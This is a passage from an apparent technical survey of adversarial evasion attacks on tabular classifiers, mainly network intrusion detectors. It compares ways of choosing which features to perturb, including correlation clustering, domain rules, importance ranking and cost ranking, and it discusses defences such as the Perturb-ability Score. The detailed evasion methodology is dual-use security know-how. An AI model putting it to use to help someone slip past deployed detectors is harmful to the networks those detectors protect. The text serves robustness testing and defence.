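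X has the same VIF, so it could have been left out instead. Y is equally close to both, and according to SciPy, different software may break such ties differently.

Single linkage is the safest rule for finding weakly coupled features because it leaves a feature alone at height h exactly when that feature is farther than h from every other feature. The other three rules also leave all of these features alone, but they sometimes do the same to a feature that has a close neighbour. Statisticians often avoid single linkage because it can chain loosely related items into one long cluster, but this isn't a problem here because only the features outside the clusters matter.

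With single linkage, the tree is therefore unnecessary, because a cut at height h corresponds to a correlation threshold of 1 − h²/2. A cut at 0.5 leaves unclustered every feature whose highest correlation with any other is below 0.875. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024) uses nearly the same method. It counts how many other features each feature is highly correlated with, using absolute values, and draws the links as a graph. Single linkage on |r| would leave a feature with a count of zero unclustered at the same threshold.

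Kumar and colleagues do not name their linkage rule. Any of the four would suit their distance, including Ward, which is correct only for Euclidean distances according to SciPy's documentation. Some published examples don't meet this condition. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, applies Ward linkage to 1 − |r|, which fails the detour test just as 1 − r does. The resulting groups may still be useful, but the heights no longer have the meaning that Ward linkage is supposed to give them.

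### Choosing where to cut

A cut near the bottom of the tree leaves most features alone, and a cut near the top leaves almost none. To choose a height, NetDiffuser uses the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the separation between clusters with the spread inside them. In the notation of mlr3cluster, a clustering package for the R language, with the matrix traces written simply as B and W:

CH = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)]

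Here n is the number of items (features, not rows) and k is the number of clusters. W is the sum of the squared distances from each item to its own cluster's centre. B is the sum of the squared distances from each cluster centre to the overall mean, each multiplied by the size of the cluster. The usual practice, as in MathWorks' *CalinskiHarabaszEvaluation*, is to pick the number of clusters that gives the highest index.

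For the six features, treated as points on the sphere, the index is:

| Number of clusters | Signed distance | Unsigned distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.75 | 9.25 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | at most 4 | 17.5 |
| 2 | at most 2.6 | at most 5.5 |

The signed distance gives four clusters, with A, B and C together and D, E and F each alone. The unsigned distance gives three because it also puts D and E together.

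To get these values for the unsigned distance, the tester must reverse the sign of column E before computing the index. Otherwise the centre of D and E lies far from both, and the index for the correct three clusters falls from 17.5 to 1.6. A tester who switches to |r| only for the tree could therefore again choose a cut that separates D and E.

NetDiffuser departs from the usual rule by comparing the CH index at two heights, h and h′, and picking the h that maximises CH(h) − CH(h′). Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that this gives the most meaningful groups, but they do not explain how to choose h′ or what range of heights to search.

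If h′ is a fixed height, subtracting its index doesn't affect which cut is chosen, so the rule picks the highest index as usual. The same happens if the search runs over h and h′ independently. The result can differ only if h′ depends on h, for example if h′ is the next cut below. If the index is 10, 30 and 32 at three successive cuts, the highest value is at the third but the largest rise is at the second. All of these readings give the same result in the six-feature example, but they may differ on a real table. The description also doesn't specify whether the index uses raw columns, standardised columns or the correlation distances. With raw columns, the features with the largest numerical scales would dominate. Kumar and colleagues have released their code, so a tester who wants to reproduce the groups can start from there.

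Even a fully specified Calinski-Harabasz cut may not suit this purpose, because the index scores clusters relative to one another. If the correlations among A, B and C rise from 0.9 to 0.99, with the unsigned distance and everything else unchanged, the index is 123 for four clusters and 45 for three. The best cut then puts D and E in separate clusters, although each still has a VIF of 5.26. Once one group is very tight, the index penalises any looser group, and traffic tables often contain near-duplicates with correlations of 0.99 or more. A fixed threshold on |r| avoids this effect and means the same thing in every table.

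### Labelling the features

Every feature belongs to a cluster at any cut, though it may be the only feature in that cluster. Kumar and colleagues presumably mean these single features when they refer to features outside the clusters.

Their pseudocode also contradicts their text. The algorithm's output line labels the set P Discrete and the set S Relative. Its later steps put the clustered features in P and the others in S, and the text calls P Relative and S Discrete. The attack algorithm perturbs S, the unclustered features, which is consistent with the text, so the output line is most likely a mistake. A programmer who relied on that line would perturb the clustered features, which the method is supposed to leave alone.

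Kumar and colleagues report how many features the attack changed in each of three public intrusion-detection datasets:

| Dataset | Features after preparation | Selected as weakly coupled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| CICIDS2017 | 77 | 30 | 39% |
| CICDDoS2019 | 78 | 27 | 35% |

These shares are high for tables where many columns are computed from the same packets. In UNSW-NB15, *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found correlated groups among the byte and packet counts and among the counters of recent connections, but no extreme correlation across the whole table. The number of selected features is not enough to establish whether they are weakly coupled, because the signed distance and a low cut would both lengthen the list.

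Kumar and colleagues describe Discrete features as relatively independent in all network traffic, whichever tool extracts them, and give minimum forward and backward packet lengths as examples. But *Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* (2026) dropped the forward and backward minimum and maximum packet lengths because each had a correlation of at least 0.9 with some other feature. That study covered traffic from internet-connected devices, so both findings may be correct for their own data. If so, a feature's label in one table should not be carried over to another.

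### What pairwise measures miss

Clustering has the same weakness as the pairwise correlations it uses. In the earlier example of ten debts and their total, the distance between the total and each debt is 1.17, so any cut below that height puts the total in a cluster by itself.

*Early-Stage IoT Device Identification Using Passive Network Traffic Analysis* dealt with such columns separately. It removed total packets and total bytes because each was the sum of a forward and a backward column. It also listed a category of features that can be derived from the remaining ones but have no strong linear correlation with any of them.

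A ratio is often only weakly correlated with the features used to compute it. For example, the average packet size is the number of bytes divided by the number of packets, but it may be only weakly correlated with either. A linear regression on the raw columns can also fail to detect the relationship, but taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, which a linear regression fits exactly.

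A tester can catch most of these cases by predicting each unclustered feature from all the other features and measuring the accuracy on held-out rows. This directly tests whether the feature is weakly coupled. If the prediction is good, the feature should come off the list, regardless of its position in the tree. A linear regression gives the VIF, and a random forest can also pick up curved relationships and interactions. In the six-feature example, this check would expose the mistake about D and E even if the tester had used the signed distance.

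### How the data change the groups

Correlations depend on the mix of classes in the data. Suppose two features are unrelated among harmless flows and also among attacks, but attacks average four standard deviations higher on both. In a table with equal numbers of each class, their correlation is 0.8. If only 1% of the flows are attacks, the correlation drops to 0.14. Pooling the classes can also hide a relationship that is positive in one class and negative in the other.

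The mix of attack and normal traffic in the data can affect which features NetDiffuser groups together. Kumar and colleagues used a balanced subset of 60,000 of the more than 2.8 million flows in CICIDS2017, and a balanced subset of one million flows from CICDDoS2019. In their training set for UNSW-NB15, 68% of the flows are attacks. An anomaly detector trained on normal traffic learns only the correlations within that traffic, so a tester who expects to face such a detector should compute the groups on normal records alone.

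Features can appear correlated by chance when a table has few rows. If 77 features were independent and normally distributed, the largest of their 2,926 pairwise correlations would typically be about 0.35 in a sample of 100 rows, compared with about 0.015 in 60,000 rows. Chance would rarely push an unrelated pair over a threshold of 0.9, but it can easily move a pair whose true correlation is near 0.9 across the threshold. Repeating the grouping on random resamples of the rows shows which features keep changing groups.

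Groups also differ between datasets. The anomaly detector in *Kitsune* (2018) clusters 115 traffic statistics by the correlation distance 1 − r and splits any cluster above a maximum size. Each cluster has its own small autoencoder, and a final autoencoder takes their errors as input. *TAD* (2022) applied the same clustering to NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017 but got unusable groups. One of its two replacement methods moves features that stood alone into the smaller clusters, because an autoencoder with a single input is of little use.

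Because Kitsune uses the signed distance, a strongly negative pair such as D and E can land in separate clusters, so that no first-layer autoencoder receives both. Changing D alone would break the relationship, but only the final autoencoder could detect this, using the errors of the first-layer autoencoders. An attacker who mistakenly treats D as weakly coupled might therefore be only slightly more likely to be detected by Kitsune.

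Removing near-duplicate features before grouping can change the groups completely. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (2026) marked pairs in CICIDS2017 with an absolute correlation above 0.95 as candidates for removal. *rCamInspector* kept all 62 of its features, although a threshold of 0.9 would have removed 20. If a tester applies a threshold just under 0.9 to the six invented features, three remain: F, one of D and E, and one of A, B and C. All three are then unclustered.

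That result is correct for the smaller table. If neither the model nor the detector uses the deleted columns, a change to A can't conflict with any other column they use. But for a detector that uses the full table, A is still just as strongly correlated with the deleted columns. Kumar and colleagues do not give their criterion for removing redundant features, so their lists apply only to the tables left after that removal.

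### Unclustered features or one from each cluster

Clustering can also be used to reduce the number of features, by keeping one from each cluster and discarding the rest. The scikit-learn tutorial clusters the features in a table of breast-cancer measurements by Spearman correlation, sets the threshold by eye and keeps the first feature of each cluster. A random forest has a test accuracy of 0.97 both before and after the other features are removed, so they added almost nothing to the prediction.

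Attacking only the representative of each cluster covers all the information in the dataset, whereas attacking only the unclustered features may miss whatever the model relies on most. But such an attack leaves the other members of each cluster in the record with their old values, whereas scikit-learn deletes them. The following table uses the Mahalanobis cost from the previous section, with every feature measured in standard deviations.

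| Rule | Features changed | Cost of raising each by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclustered, unsigned distance | F | 1 |
| One per cluster, unsigned distance | A, D, F | 13.05 |
| Unclustered, signed distance | D, E, F | 21 |

If B, C and E were absent from the table, raising A, D and F would cost only 3. The presence of B, C and E adds the other 10.05. The signed distance gives the worst result here because D and E normally move in opposite directions, and the attack raises both. If it raised D and lowered E, the whole change would cost 2.05.

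Changing one representative may also have little effect on the model. In the tutorial, shuffling any single feature lowered the forest's accuracy by at most 0.012, because correlated features contained the same information. According to the tutorial, this does not hold for every model. For models where it does, changing A alone breaks its correlation with B and C and may still leave the prediction unchanged.

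## Checking the groups against rules and against what can be changed

In a network flow, forward packets travel from the machine that opened the connection to the other one. Suppose a flow has three forward packets, of 40, 60 and 80 bytes. Its record lists a minimum forward packet length of 40 and a mean of 60. If a tester raises the minimum to 70 and changes nothing else, the record becomes impossible, because a mean can't be lower than the minimum.

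The two columns may still be only weakly correlated across the table. For instance, the smallest packet might carry no data and have almost the same length in every flow, while the mean length varies with the content. Weak correlation does not guarantee that changing a feature keeps the flow valid. Kumar and colleagues hold that changing their weakly coupled features does keep it valid, and they count minimum packet lengths among those features.

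Keeping the minimum below the mean isn't enough either. For n packets, the columns have to satisfy:

(n − 1) × minimum + maximum ≤ total ≤ minimum + (n − 1) × maximum

The three packets total 180 bytes. If the tester raises the minimum to 55, it is still below the mean, but only 45 bytes remain for the third packet, which is less than the new minimum. With the count, total and maximum fixed, the minimum can be anywhere from 20 to 50. If the table also has a column for the standard deviation of packet length, the minimum must stay at its original value of 40.

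In a flow of several hundred packets, the same columns allow the minimum to vary much more. A correlation describes the table as a whole, but a rule applies to each record and restricts some records far more than others. A statistical group is therefore only a list of candidates, and the tester still has to find out which changes the rules permit and which the assumed attacker could make.

### Groupings made from domain knowledge

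Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, attack an intrusion detector that learns by reinforcement, from rewards for its decisions. They sort the 76 inputs for the CICIDS2018 dataset into modified, related and unmodified features. The attack perturbs the five modified features directly: the forward and backward packet counts, the forward and backward byte totals, and the duration of the flow. It recalculates eight related features from these, for example:

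forward packets per second = forward packets × 10⁶ / duration in microseconds

The other 63 inputs keep their values. Researchers assigned all the labels by hand. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the source of the grouping, reports that no documentation of the dataset gave the formulas, so the researchers worked them out and checked them.

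The list of related features omits the dataset's column for mean backward packet length, which by definition equals backward bytes divided by backward packets. The attack recalculates the average backward segment size using the same formula but leaves the mean packet length fixed. After a change to the byte total, the record holds two different values for the same quantity.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) sorts features by who controls them, following *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021). Directly controllable features include the numbers of packets and bytes the attacker sends. Indirectly controllable features are aggregates that the attacker can influence by repeating some behaviour across many flows. The remote machine or the network determines the uncontrollable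 features.

Li lists the directly controllable features for each dataset. After each perturbation, a program restores whole numbers, permitted ranges and the relations among counts, totals, minima, means and maxima, so the derived columns stay consistent with the changed features. To find the derived columns, Li perturbs the directly controllable features at random, runs the program and marks any other columns that change. This avoids tracing the formulas by hand, but it can find only dependencies already written into the program.

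*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* relies on primary features, whose values limit the values other features can take. Sheatsley and colleagues used their knowledge of networks to choose the transport protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP) as the primary feature. They then learned from the data which features may appear with each protocol, allowing a combination if at least one training row contains it. In NSL-KDD, this permits 112 features with TCP, 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP.

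If the attack changes a flow's service from TFTP, which runs over UDP, to FTP, which runs over TCP, the algorithm switches the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that TCP does not permit to zero. However, such rules can't express a relation between two numeric values. If the training data contain some TCP flows with a minimum of 70 and others with a mean of 60, a record with both values passes, even though a minimum can't exceed the mean.

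Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, applied similar rules to the output of seven attacks on an NSL-KDD classifier. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. After they removed the invalid records, what they call the severity of the attacks fell by between 52% and 99.8% in most cases. The filter printed in the paper covers TCP flows and checks protocols, services, flags and binary values, but not relations between continuous columns, so some of the records it passes could still be impossible.

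Experts can also disagree about the same column. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change the number of backward packets, presumably because they can provoke more replies. In Li's list for RT-IoT2022, a table of traffic from internet-connected devices, the attacker can't change that number.

### How the two approaches compare

| | Grouping by correlation | Grouping by domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
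| Labour | Little, once the tester has chosen the settings | Somebody has to find and check every formula |
| Coverage | Every column that varies | Only the columns that somebody has analysed |
| Typical error | Misses a rule between weakly correlated columns | Omits a formula or misjudges what the attacker can change |
| New dataset | The tester has to recompute the groups, which may differ | Formulas carry over if the columns have the same definitions |

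Kumar and colleagues object that choosing features by hand is "neither practical nor efficient for real-time attacks". This matters less to a tester, who works offline and can reuse the formulas for every table that the same extraction tool produces. The controllability labels are harder to reuse because they depend on the assumed attacker as well as the columns. For example, an attacker who controls both ends of a connection can change backward packets as freely as forward ones.

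Rules and clustering can catch different problems. In the loan example, income and time in the job usually move together, but no formula links them, so a list of rules can't show that changing one without the other is unrealistic. The changed record would still be valid, but the tester can use clustering to spot the problem.

### A procedure that combines them

1. Take the immutable columns off the list of candidates, but keep them in the table when measuring dependence, because the detector still sees them.
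2. Write down every formula and inequality, and run them on the unaltered data with a small tolerance for rounding. If many genuine records break a rule, either the rule is wrong or the column contains errors. Take the columns that a formula determines off the list too, since the attack will have to recalculate them.
3. Cluster the features and keep as candidates the remaining columns that fall outside every cluster.
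4. Change each candidate alone in a few hundred genuine records, both upwards and downwards, by the largest amount that the test will allow. Recalculate the derived columns and count how many records break a rule.

In the loan table, the first step removes age and the second removes total debt. Time in the job might remain until the fourth. If an applicant has been in the job for 24 months, adding 50 months (one standard deviation in the earlier example) is plausible at age 37, but at age 20 it would mean the applicant started the job at 13.

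If only a few records fail, the tester can limit the change in those records. If many fail, the column belongs with the dependent features, even if its correlations are weak. Increases and decreases need separate results, because a column may have room to fall but not to rise.

Passing the fourth step means only that a record breaks none of the listed rules, so it is useful to include some edits that should fail, such as the minimum of 55 in the three-packet flow. If a checker accepts this record, it includes the inequality between minimum and mean but lacks the one involving the total.

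### Valid records that match nothing real

A record can satisfy every rule and still describe something that could not have happened. Suppose a table of card payments has a column for the number of purchases the customer made in the past hour. Lowering that number from eight to three in one row breaks no rule within the row, but the table still has rows for the five purchases that the new count leaves out.

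Security researchers call a change to the row a feature-space attack and a change to what the row describes, such as the traffic, a problem-space attack. NetDiffuser is a feature-space attack. Kumar and colleagues assume an attacker who slightly adjusts a flow's features after extraction, such as the mean time between forward packets. Li also works with rows and states that a row can pass all the checks without matching any possible sequence of packets.

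elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique that they first posted in 2023, consider feature-space attacks highly impractical. An outsider has no access to the row, which the detector computes internally. The attacker would have to find traffic that produces the desired row, usually without knowing which features the detector uses and without seeing its output.

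Changing the traffic also has side effects on other features. Lengthening the longest gap between packets changes the duration, the packets per second and the mean gap, and these changes may move the model's score in the wrong direction. Finally, the changed traffic must still work as an attack. Adding delays, for instance, weakens an attack that floods a server.

The attack in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* illustrates this last difficulty. On one NSL-KDD model, it succeeded against at least 99% of the records in every attack class and changed about four features on average. In nearly all of the altered records, it set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because IRC flows in the data are mostly harmless. The altered records satisfy the learned rules, but an attack on a web server would no longer reach its target if it were sent as chat traffic.

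elShehaby and Matrawy accept that some published attacks come closer to being practical, though they find a catch in each:

- One attack pads packets with random bytes, without any knowledge of the model. The padding can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect.
- A second infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, and uses variance inflation factors to filter features so that correlations survive. Those signs also vary with network load and hardware.
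- A third trains surrogate models and changes only durations, packet counts and byte counts in real traffic. It assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

The padding attack addresses the critique most directly because it alters real packets and needs no feedback. In a separate study, elShehaby and Matrawy ran it against four models. It succeeded on 39.4% of UDP attempts and 22.5% of TCP attempts against a support vector machine, and on 38.4% of UDP attempts against a convolutional network, but never against a random forest or a simple neural network.

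The 2024 review *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* also finds significant gaps in how well published attacks apply in practice. It recommends that a threat model specify whether the attacker changes traffic or features. A feature-space test can still show how a model handles valid records, which is useful even if no attacker could produce some of them.

But a real attacker could do better than such a test suggests. Padding a packet changes the total, the mean and often the maximum together. A test that changes only weakly coupled features leaves out the records that padding would produce, so a low attack success rate is not evidence that the model would withstand padded traffic.

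### Removing the features that an attacker can change

A defender can use the same analysis to decide which features a model should not rely on. For this purpose elShehaby and Matrawy devised the Perturb-ability Score, which they describe in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*. It runs from 0, for features that are very hard to change in real traffic, to 1. The score is the fifth root of the product of five factors:

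| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Function | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and features such as the service; otherwise 1 |
| Possible values | 0.5 for a binary feature, rising to 1 at 255 values; 0 for a constant |
| Correlation | 0.5 + 0.5/2ᶜ, where c is the number of highly correlated features |
| Access | 1 if the attacker can change the feature directly or through a highly correlated forward feature; 0.5 if it is tied to several forward features; 0 if the attacker has no access |
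| Whole flow | 0.5 for features such as means, which depend on every packet; otherwise 1 |

A single factor of 0 makes the score 0, which puts the feature in the low class. The high class starts at 0.87, the fifth root of 0.5, so a feature with one factor of 0.5 and four of 1 still belongs to it. If the forward packet-length minimum has more than 255 possible values and is highly correlated with two features, its score is the fifth root of 0.625, or 0.91, which puts it in the high class. The forward packet-length mean, with the same number of correlated features, scores 0.79 and falls in the medium class.

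Correlation alone cannot take a feature out of the high class, because the correlation factor always stays above 0.5. elShehaby and Matrawy chose this limit deliberately, since some attacks are blind and do not follow gradients. In NetDiffuser, however, strong correlation is enough to exclude a feature from the attack. A defender who removed only the weakly coupled features would leave the model vulnerable to an attacker who changes correlated features together.

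In UNSW-NB15, 18 of 47 features are in the high class and 25 are in the low class. In a corrected version of CICIDS2018, 31 of 88 are in the high class and 38 are in the low class. When elShehaby and Matrawy retrained a neural network on only the low-class features, its accuracy fell from 98.83% to 98.79% on UNSW-NB15 and did not measurably drop on CICIDS2018.

The loss may be small because the low class includes the region of the destination address and the application that uses the port, which might identify particular machines in a benchmark. However, accuracy also held up on a third dataset, of malware traffic, from which elShehaby and Matrawy had removed the addresses.

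They also tried a version that saves computation by not retraining the model. It replaces the other features with a neutral value, such as the median, when the model makes a prediction. This can fail badly if the model relies on those features. On the malware traffic, a support vector machine's recall (the share of malicious flows it caught) fell from 99.7% to 30.6%. Recalibrating the model and its decision threshold recovered much of the loss.

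With either version, the success rate of the padding attack fell to 0% for every model. The less demanding version also reduced the success rate of a constrained feature-space attack on UNSW-NB15 from 59.7% to 0%. These rates are the number of successes divided by all attempts, and only records that the model originally classified correctly can count as successes. An attack that alters only columns the model no longer uses should have a success rate of zero, so the result depends on having put the columns in the right classes.

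Removing features reduced accuracy more in Li's tests on RT-IoT2022, which used language models that return a set of labels intended to contain the correct one 95% of the time. With all features, three models ranked the correct label first for at least 99.4% of unaltered records, but for only 5% to 12% under attack. Li then removed the directly controllable features and everything derived from them, which left five features. None of 180 attack rounds changed the models' input, but accuracy on unaltered records fell to between 85.7% and 92.2%.

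Removing only the directly controllable features reduced accuracy less. One model was then 94.2% accurate on unaltered records, and its accuracy fell to 93.2% under attack because the attack could still affect it through the derived columns.

One of the five features Li kept is flow duration. Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker to change it, and the Perturb-ability Score puts it in the high class for UNSW-NB15. Li's guarantee covers only the changes the threat model allows, so it would not hold against an attacker who can make a flow last longer. A tester evaluating a defence of this kind should also attack the columns the defender assumes are fixed, one at a time. This would show how much accuracy the model would lose if the defender were wrong about one of them.

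## Choosing which features to change, and how many

Many features may remain even after a tester removes the immutable and dependent columns. For example, Itzhakev and colleagues attacked models trained on a table of Twitter accounts in which an attacker could change 109 of the 115 features. The tester still has to decide which features to change first and when to stop.

### Changing unimportant features or important ones

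Ballet and colleagues put most of the change into features that matter little. They expect someone who checks a loan application to look closely at the income and hardly at all at, say, the number of pets. Their attack, LowProFool, searches for the perturbation δ that minimises:

L(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂

Here t is the label the attacker wants, and the loss L falls as the model's output approaches t. The vector v holds a weight for each feature, and v ⊙ δ multiplies each feature's change by its weight. A larger λ more strongly discourages changes to heavily weighted features. Each weight is the absolute Pearson correlation between the feature and the label, scaled so that v has length 1, and is used as a stand-in for an expert's judgement.

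The attack starts from the unaltered record, follows the gradient for a fixed number of steps and keeps every feature within the range found in the data. It returns the record with the smallest weighted change among those it produced that the model labelled t.

Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, disagree and change the most important features. Their attack, FIGA, ranks the features by how well they separate the classes and changes the top n. With every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the new value is:

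xᵢ′ = xᵢ + dᵢ · (ε/n) · Σⱼ xⱼ

The direction dᵢ is +1 if feature i has a higher mean in the target class and −1 if it has a lower mean. The total change is ε times the sum of the record's values, split equally among the n features. FIGA then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, and rounds whole-number features back towards their original values. It needs the class means and a ranking of the features, but no access to the model. The printed pseudocode subtracts the means in the wrong order, which would move the record away from the target class, so a tester should follow the written description instead.

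The two rules are based on different assumptions about who is checking. Ballet and colleagues assume an expert who reads the record itself. Gressel and colleagues study phishing websites, where the victim sees the page but not the table of features.

A linear model shows how much the rules differ. Suppose three uncorrelated features with variance 1 have weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the attacker has to raise the score by 3. Under LowProFool's weighted measure of size, the smallest sufficient change moves each feature in proportion to wᵢ/vᵢ², where wᵢ is the feature's weight in the model and vᵢ is the importance LowProFool assigns it. If v is proportional to the model's weights, every feature contributes equally to the increase in the score, so the least influential feature has to move furthest.

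| Rule | Changes to features 1, 2 and 3 | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weighted change (LowProFool) | 0.5, 1, 2 | 3 | 2.29 | 2 |
| Most influential feature (FIGA, n = 1) | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two most influential (FIGA, n = 2) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| All three equally (FIGA, n = 3) | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 | 3 | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Smallest L2 | 1.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 3 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
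| Least influential feature alone | 0, 0, 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

LowProFool's change is 1.75 times as long as the shortest one. Ballet and colleagues found a similar ratio on four public tables of credit data, where LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as long as those of DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest path across the model's decision boundary. LowProFool succeeded on almost 95% of records, with a low of 86% on one table, and DeepFool on about 100%. LowProFool's changes were smaller by the weighted norm, at only 60% of DeepFool's on one table. This is weak evidence that an expert would overlook the changes, because LowProFool minimises that norm directly.

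Later tests by He et al. were less favourable. They ran LowProFool on two purely numeric medical tables and judged its changes the most perceptible of the three attacks they tested that have no fixed budget. In two diabetes records that they print, it raised the patient's glucose from below 90 to 199, although glucose was one of the model's two most important features. One likely reason is that LowProFool penalises changes to important features but doesn't forbid them. If the penalty's weight, λ, is too small, the gradient of the loss dominates, and that gradient is largest for the features the attack is supposed to avoid changing.

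Gressel and colleagues tested FIGA on a table of 52 features from about 349,000 phishing and legitimate websites. They define the success rate as the fall in recall divided by the original recall. They tried every n from 1 to 52, 50 values of ε up to 4 and five ways of ranking the features, and report the best combination for each model:

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Features changed | ε |
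|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.6% | 0% | 6 | 0.246 |
| Neural network | 96.6% | 0% | 7 | 0.57 |
| XGBoost | 97.0% | 0.4% | 20 | 4 |
| Random forest | 97.5% | 3.7% | 21 | 4 |
| Decision tree | 96.1% | 1.3% | 25 | 4 |

The tree models required far larger changes. If a record's scaled values sum to 5, the attack on logistic regression moves each chosen feature by about a fifth of its range. For the same record, the attack on XGBoost moves each of 20 features by its full range, so they all take the lowest or highest value in the training data. The model may well misclassify such a record, but the record is unlikely to pass as genuine.

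### Ranking by what a change costs

Kireev and colleagues give each change a price and choose the one that raises the model's score most per unit of cost. In their notation, f is the score for the class the attacker wants, v the current record, and t a record that differs from v in one feature. At each step the attack moves to the t with the highest value of:

(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t)

In the fraud example from Kireev and colleagues, the cost c is an amount of money, not the detectability cost discussed earlier. The attack keeps changing features until the label changes or the budget runs out. The attacker can also set the budget to what a successful attack would earn minus the profit they require. Kireev and colleagues regard LowProFool's rule as a special case in which the important features are the expensive ones to change.

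Choosing the best value at each step can waste money. Suppose that a score of 0.30 has to rise above 0.50 and that three changes are available, whose effects add up:

| Change | Rise in score | Cost | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | $10 | 0.021 |
| B | 0.12 | $3 | 0.040 |
| C | 0.06 | $1 | 0.060 |

The attack makes change C and then B, which brings the score to 0.48, but it still needs A. It spends $14 on three features when A alone would have worked for $10. With a budget of $12 it would fail, and a tester might wrongly conclude that no affordable attack exists.

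Kireev and colleagues checked for this by also computing the lowest-cost attack possible. Their original attack cost the minimum for the median record and 1.8 times the minimum on average, but for a few records it cost more than 100 times the minimum. Keeping the 10 or 100 best candidates at each step, instead of only one, changed the success rate by at most one percentage point.

Accounting for an attacker's costs and gains can change how vulnerable a model appears. On a table of Twitter accounts used to detect bots, the attack with an unlimited budget succeeded on 87% of records, averaged over three models. The success rate fell to 21.6% when the attacker could spend no more than they would gain. On a table of card transactions, where the attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type, the same restriction lowered the rate from 68.2% to 56.2%.

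These results depend on the costs, which the tester has to estimate. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another and added up the costs feature by feature. Their ranking therefore doesn't account for a detector that flags a change in one of two correlated features without a matching change in the other.

### Important features against random ones

The most detailed comparison of selection rules is in the study by Itzhakev and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in January 2026. They used three tables:

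| Table | Records | Features | Features the attacker can change | Records attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful users on Twitter | 4,971 | 115 | 109 | 182 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 83,978 | 74 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Video transmission quality | 54,825 | 23 | 9 | 1,000 |

The video table belongs to a company and is not public. The targets trained on each table were four models that combine many decision trees: gradient boosting, XGBoost, LightGBM and a random forest. The attacker could not see inside the targets, so it trained a neural network as a surrogate on separate data. It attacked only records that both the target and the surrogate had classified correctly.

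At each step, the attack selected two new features and added the feature most correlated with them, although the appendix describes adding one correlated feature for each of the two. It then adjusted all the features selected so far to mislead the surrogate, while keeping the record close to the original in the surrogate's internal representation. On the intensive-care data, it also reset some dependent features to values predicted by regression. The attack stopped when the surrogate made an error or no features were left. It then submitted the result to the target once.

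One version of the attack selected features at random. The other four ranked them by SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction into a contribution from each feature. These four versions differed only in which kind of tree model supplied the SHAP values, and the attacker trained that model too. Against the gradient-boosting target, the share of attacked records that misled both the surrogate and the target was:

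| Selection rule | Twitter | Intensive care | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7% | 8.2% | 49.8% |
| LightGBM importance | 44.0% | 22.2% | 50.2% |
| Gradient-boosting importance | 69.8% | 39.9% | 50.3% |
| XGBoost importance | 82.4% | 37.1% | 49.7% |
| Random-forest importance | 85.7% | 40.5% | 49.8% |

Selecting features by importance also beat selecting them at random against the other three targets on the Twitter and intensive-care data. The choice of rule barely affected the surrogate, which made an error on 98.9% of the Twitter records under every rule, but it did affect how often those errors carried over to the target. Evidently, changing a randomly chosen feature can change the surrogate's output even if the tree models make little use of that feature.

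Taking the feature ranking from the same kind of model as the target did not help. Against the LightGBM target on the Twitter data, attacks succeeded 45.1% of the time with LightGBM's importance values and 84.1% of the time with a random forest's. A tester who tries only one ranking could therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

On the video data, every rule succeeded about half the time. The attack adds at least three of the nine features per step, so it runs out of features within three steps and the order of selection hardly matters. Half of the attacked records came from each class, so the 50% success rate could also arise if the attack works on nearly every record of one class and almost none of the other.

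Itzhakev and colleagues also ran two attacks that query the target directly, HopSkipJump and the boundary attack. Both start from a record that has almost every feature changed and that the target already misclassifies, then bring it closer to the original. On the Twitter data, they succeeded on every record but changed about 103 features, compared with about 7 for the surrogate attacks. This difference is largely due to the starting point, since the surrogate attacks begin with the unchanged record and alter a few more features at a time. HopSkipJump also needed about 120,000 queries per record.

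### How often detectors flagged each rule

Itzhakev and colleagues then ran the altered records through an isolation forest and an autoencoder, trained separately for each class. Both detectors flagged less than 5% of genuine records. The ranges below cover the four targets.

| Attack | Twitter, isolation forest | Twitter, autoencoder | Intensive care, isolation forest | Intensive care, autoencoder |
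|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 14–29% | 20–40% | 50–65% | Low |
| Gradient-boosting or random-forest importance | At most 10–20% | At most 15–25% | Under 30% | Under 30% |
| LightGBM or XGBoost importance | Almost none | Almost none | Under 30% | Under 30% |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 50% | 95–97% | 50–78% |

On the video data, the detectors flagged almost no records from any surrogate attack. On the other two tables, random selection was less successful and often easier to detect. This fits the earlier point that an attack has to change a feature with little influence by a large amount to alter the prediction.

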